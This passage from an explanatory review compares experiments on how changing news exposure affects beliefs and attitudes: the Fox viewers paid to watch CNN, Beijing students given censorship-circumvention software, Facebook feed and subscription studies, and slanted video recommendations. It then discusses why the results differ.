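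The viewers who were paid to watch CNN still did not get a fair sample of the news, because CNN also selected its stories, by a different rule from Fox's. Kalla told CNN that Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, a set of agreements between Israel and Arab states, about 15 times as much as CNN had. The *Journal of Politics* published the final version of the study in 2025. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarises its result as substantial learning and more moderate attitudes on the topics that CNN covered.

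### Uncensored internet in Beijing

A viewer who distrusts Fox can change the channel, but a censor can make every domestic outlet leave out the same facts. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave Chinese students a way around the censorship and found that access alone changed little. According to their 2018 draft, they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and followed them for 18 months. They set aside the 331 who already used software to get past the censors, and gave about two thirds of the rest a free subscription to such software.

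Of the students who received only the subscription, 55% activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated that account. Even the students who used the software regularly spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang gave another 650 students both the software and encouragement. For two months they sent the students newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect on what the students read. For the next two months they ran four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The students began to read the site and, after the payments stopped, kept reading it for about 3.4 minutes a week on average. They read much more in some weeks. Their reading time was 157% above its average when news broke of the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies.

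The last survey took place about a year after the encouragement ended. Out of seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had not reported, the encouraged students got 0.9 more right than the others, but they did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They were also 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Almost nobody in any group claimed to have heard of a protest that Chen and Yang had made up, so the students were not just saying yes to everything.

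Attitudes also shifted. On a scale from 0 to 10, the encouraged students' trust in the central government was about 1.6 points lower, and their satisfaction with its economic performance was about 1.3 points lower. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21.1% among the other students.

Knowing more about censored events did not make the students better forecasters. Chen and Yang paid them for accurate guesses about where the Shanghai stock index would close at the end of 2017. It closed at 3,307. The encouraged students guessed 3,046 on average, about 261 points too low, while the others' average was about 56 points too high. The encouraged students were also too optimistic about American growth, and were no less confident in their guesses than the others. They may have treated the *New York Times*'s stories about China as a fair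 sample, although its editors also select what to publish.

More than 99% of the students knew about internet censorship at the start. They knew that a selection rule existed, but many thought foreign outlets would add little to what they could read at home. Chen and Yang think this is an important reason why access alone did so little. People who underestimate how much is missing have little reason to look for it, and they can't correct the estimate without looking. The quizzes led some of the students to look and correct theirs. About 23% of them paid to renew the software when the free subscription ran out.

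### Subscribing to the other side on Facebook

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) used a gentler method to change people's feeds. The experiment included 37,492 American Facebook users, according to Levy's 2019 draft. Levy invited some to subscribe to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, and made no offer to a third group. About half of those invited accepted at least one subscription. Levy did not ask participants to read anything, and surveyed them again about two months later.

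People visited the websites of the outlets they were randomly assigned, even when those outlets opposed their own political leanings. Among those who subscribed, the liberal and conservative groups differed in the average slant of the news sites they visited by about as much as New York and South Carolina do.

Levy found a precisely estimated effect close to zero on participants' opinions about political issues in the news at the time, such as the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Subscribing to opposing outlets rather than like-minded ones did slightly change feelings about the parties. It narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by about 1 degree on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. That gap had grown by 3.8 degrees in the United States between 1996 and 2016.

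Levy suggests that people learned the reasons behind the other side's positions without adopting those positions. Someone who cares most about taxes might read about how a policy affects immigrants, give that little weight in their own opinion, and still see why the other party, which gives it more weight, disagrees. The model fits the results, but Levy proposed it to explain them, so they are not a test of it.

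Facebook's software was less likely to show people posts from an opposing outlet than from a like-minded one, even when they had subscribed to the opposing outlet. This contributed more to the difference in exposure than people's reluctance to subscribe to opposing outlets did. Levy calculates that if Facebook users saw equal amounts of news from each side, the gap in party feeling would shrink by 3.76 degrees, undoing almost all of its growth since 1996. That figure extrapolates from a much smaller change, and Levy advises caution about it.

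In an older experiment with printed newspapers, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave people in Virginia free subscriptions to either the *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times* before the 2005 election for governor. Levy reports that neither paper affected people's knowledge or opinions, but both increased the Democratic share of the vote. The sample was small, so this may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that readers simply move towards whatever side a newspaper takes.

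### Fewer like-minded posts

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups further down the feeds of half of the 23,377 participants. It did not tell participants which half they were in. The change cut like-minded content by about a third. Most of the freed space went to sources near the political middle, and the share of content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

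The surveys after the election covered eight main outcomes, including dislike of the other party, extreme opinions and beliefs about election misconduct. For seven of them, the estimated effect was no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth was how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, which increased by an estimated 0.056 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues are confident that none of the effects was as large as 0.12. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people who had started with especially like-minded feeds, but none of the 272 comparisons was statistically significant.

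The change in political information was smaller than it looks from the percentages. A typical person in the control group saw 267 posts a day, about 55 of them from the other side. A typical person with the altered feed saw 255, about 71 of them from the other side. If 7% of these posts were political, as they were for the median American user, the experiment added about one political post a day from the other side and removed three or four from their own side.

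People also partly offset the change. They were more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to respond to each post from the other side. But they did not report using more like-minded outlets outside Facebook, so they do not seem to have replaced the missing posts elsewhere.

### Slanted video recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos. In three of their four experiments, each with about 2,500 Americans, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations. The site used either a slanted rule, with three of the four recommendations on the same side as the last video, or a balanced rule, with two on each side. People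 watched up to five videos, taking 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the policy before and after.

The slanted rule changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and found two clear effects, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. An earlier minimum-wage experiment with a different sample showed neither effect.

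Such a slanted rule can make only a small difference over five videos. Someone who chose at random would pick about 62% of their videos from the first video's side, instead of 50%. Over four choices, that adds up to about half a video more from that side. The actual difference was about half a video for conservatives and a quarter for liberals.

Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned moderates to start with a liberal or a conservative video. This affected their opinions more than the recommendations did, with estimates two or three times the smallest recommendation effect that the experiments could reliably detect. For someone choosing at random, starting with a video from one side instead of the other means watching about one more video from that side under the balanced rule, and about two more under the slanted rule. So the videos could persuade people, but the recommendations didn't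 change enough of the videos they watched.

In the fourth experiment, people could not choose what to watch, and some watched a sequence that grew steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues again found no substantial effect on attitudes. They also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led users to get a more balanced mix of news, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

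### Why the results differ

The experiments changed very different amounts of information:

| Experiment | Difference in what people saw | Beliefs about facts and events | Attitudes and party feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla | About 23 hours of CNN in four weeks | 10 to 13 points on some questions | Lower ratings of Trump, same party loyalty |
| Chen and Yang | About three hours of the *New York Times* in a year | 0.9 more correct answers out of seven | Trust in government down 1.6 points out of 10 |
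| Levy | Subscriptions to opposing outlets for two months | Not a main outcome | Gap in party feeling down 1 degree, same opinions |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Four or five political posts a day for three months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Liu and colleagues | Half a video or less | Not a main outcome | 0.05 or less on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Differences in how much the experiments changed what people saw explain part of the pattern. If Facebook users spend ten seconds on each political post, Nyhan and colleagues changed a little over an hour of each user's political reading over three months. Broockman and Kalla changed about 20 times as much in one month.

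But the Beijing students read the *New York Times* for only a few minutes a week, and they changed at least as much as the Fox viewers did. (Some of them also read more Wikipedia, so the newspaper may not account for the whole change.) They stood out because so much of what they read was new to them. A Bayesian learns nothing from hearing a known fact again. Every Chinese outlet had left out the same events, so the students could learn of something entirely new to them from a single foreign article. An American who sees one more opposing post on Facebook has probably met the same point on television or at work. The Fox viewers fell between these two groups. They could have learned about the pandemic from other channels, but Broockman and Kalla had picked people who watched CNN for less than half an hour a month.

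The effect of changing a feed also depends on whether the change shows people facts they were missing. Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by who had shared them, not by what they said, so the altered feeds had somewhat less uncivil language and many different posts about ordinary life, but did not necessarily contain any fact that a user's own side had hidden. Posts like these might make the other party seem more or less likeable, but they give a Bayesian little reason to change their mind about whether an election was fair.

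The same evidence moves a settled belief less, and surveys may not detect the change. Suppose someone reads an article with a likelihood ratio of 3 against a claim. An undecided person drops from 50% to 25%, but one who was 99% sure drops only to 97%, a change too small for most questionnaires to pick up. This fits the Fox viewers, who changed their minds about that month's events but kept their views on race and climate change. It fits the Beijing students less well, since those who began with the most favourable views of the government changed more than the rest, perhaps because they had the most to learn.

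### How much feeds matter

The evidence supports the view that filter bubbles created by Facebook's ranking of posts matter little for most adults over three months. On a yes-or-no question, a shift of 10 percentage points is at least 0.2 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out average effects that large on all their main outcomes, so making Facebook feeds less like-minded had no average effect comparable to that of watching CNN for a month.

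The same reading is wrong if it means that one-sided information is harmless. Fox viewers and Beijing students both changed their beliefs when someone changed the information they received. That information had been one-sided because the viewers had chosen a channel and a government had blocked websites, not because of a personalised algorithm. Levy's experiment is the main exception, since it found that Facebook's software held back opposing news and that such news slightly improved feelings about the other party. But that improvement came from the subscriptions, and Levy could not measure what the withheld posts would have done.

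Another possibility, which none of the feed experiments can exclude, is that feeds matter only over years. In Bowen and colleagues' simulation of climate opinion, each round of news stands for about half a year, so a three-month experiment would end before the first round was over. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but all their participants had used it before the experiment began. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and adding such content might do more harm than removing it does good.

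The Fox experiment is some evidence against the idea that beliefs build up slowly. If years of Fox had given its viewers a large amount of evidence, four weeks of CNN should hardly have changed their beliefs, yet their beliefs changed within a month and changed back within two. The Beijing students' new beliefs lasted, but many of those students were still reading the new sources. In both cases, what people were seeing at the time seems to have mattered more than everything they had seen before, at least for beliefs about recent events. This may not apply to party loyalty, which did not change.

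Researchers may also have measured the wrong outcomes. The theorems about selected evidence concern beliefs that can be true or false, but Levy, as well as Liu and colleagues, mostly asked what people thought of policies and parties. A person can learn that a minimum wage has cost fewer jobs than they thought and still oppose it. This cannot be the whole explanation, however. Nyhan and colleagues did ask about false claims and found no change. Broockman and Kalla, like Chen and Yang, found changes in attitudes as well as in factual beliefs.

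General questions about false claims can miss what people have learned. If Chen and Yang had asked only about events that Chinese media covered, they would have concluded that the students learned nothing about current affairs. To run the same test on a feed, researchers would need to record which facts the altered version added or removed, and ask about those. They could also ask users what they think the feed leaves out, which was not among the main outcomes of the feed experiments. The Fox viewers and the Beijing students both came to think their usual sources hid more than they had realised.
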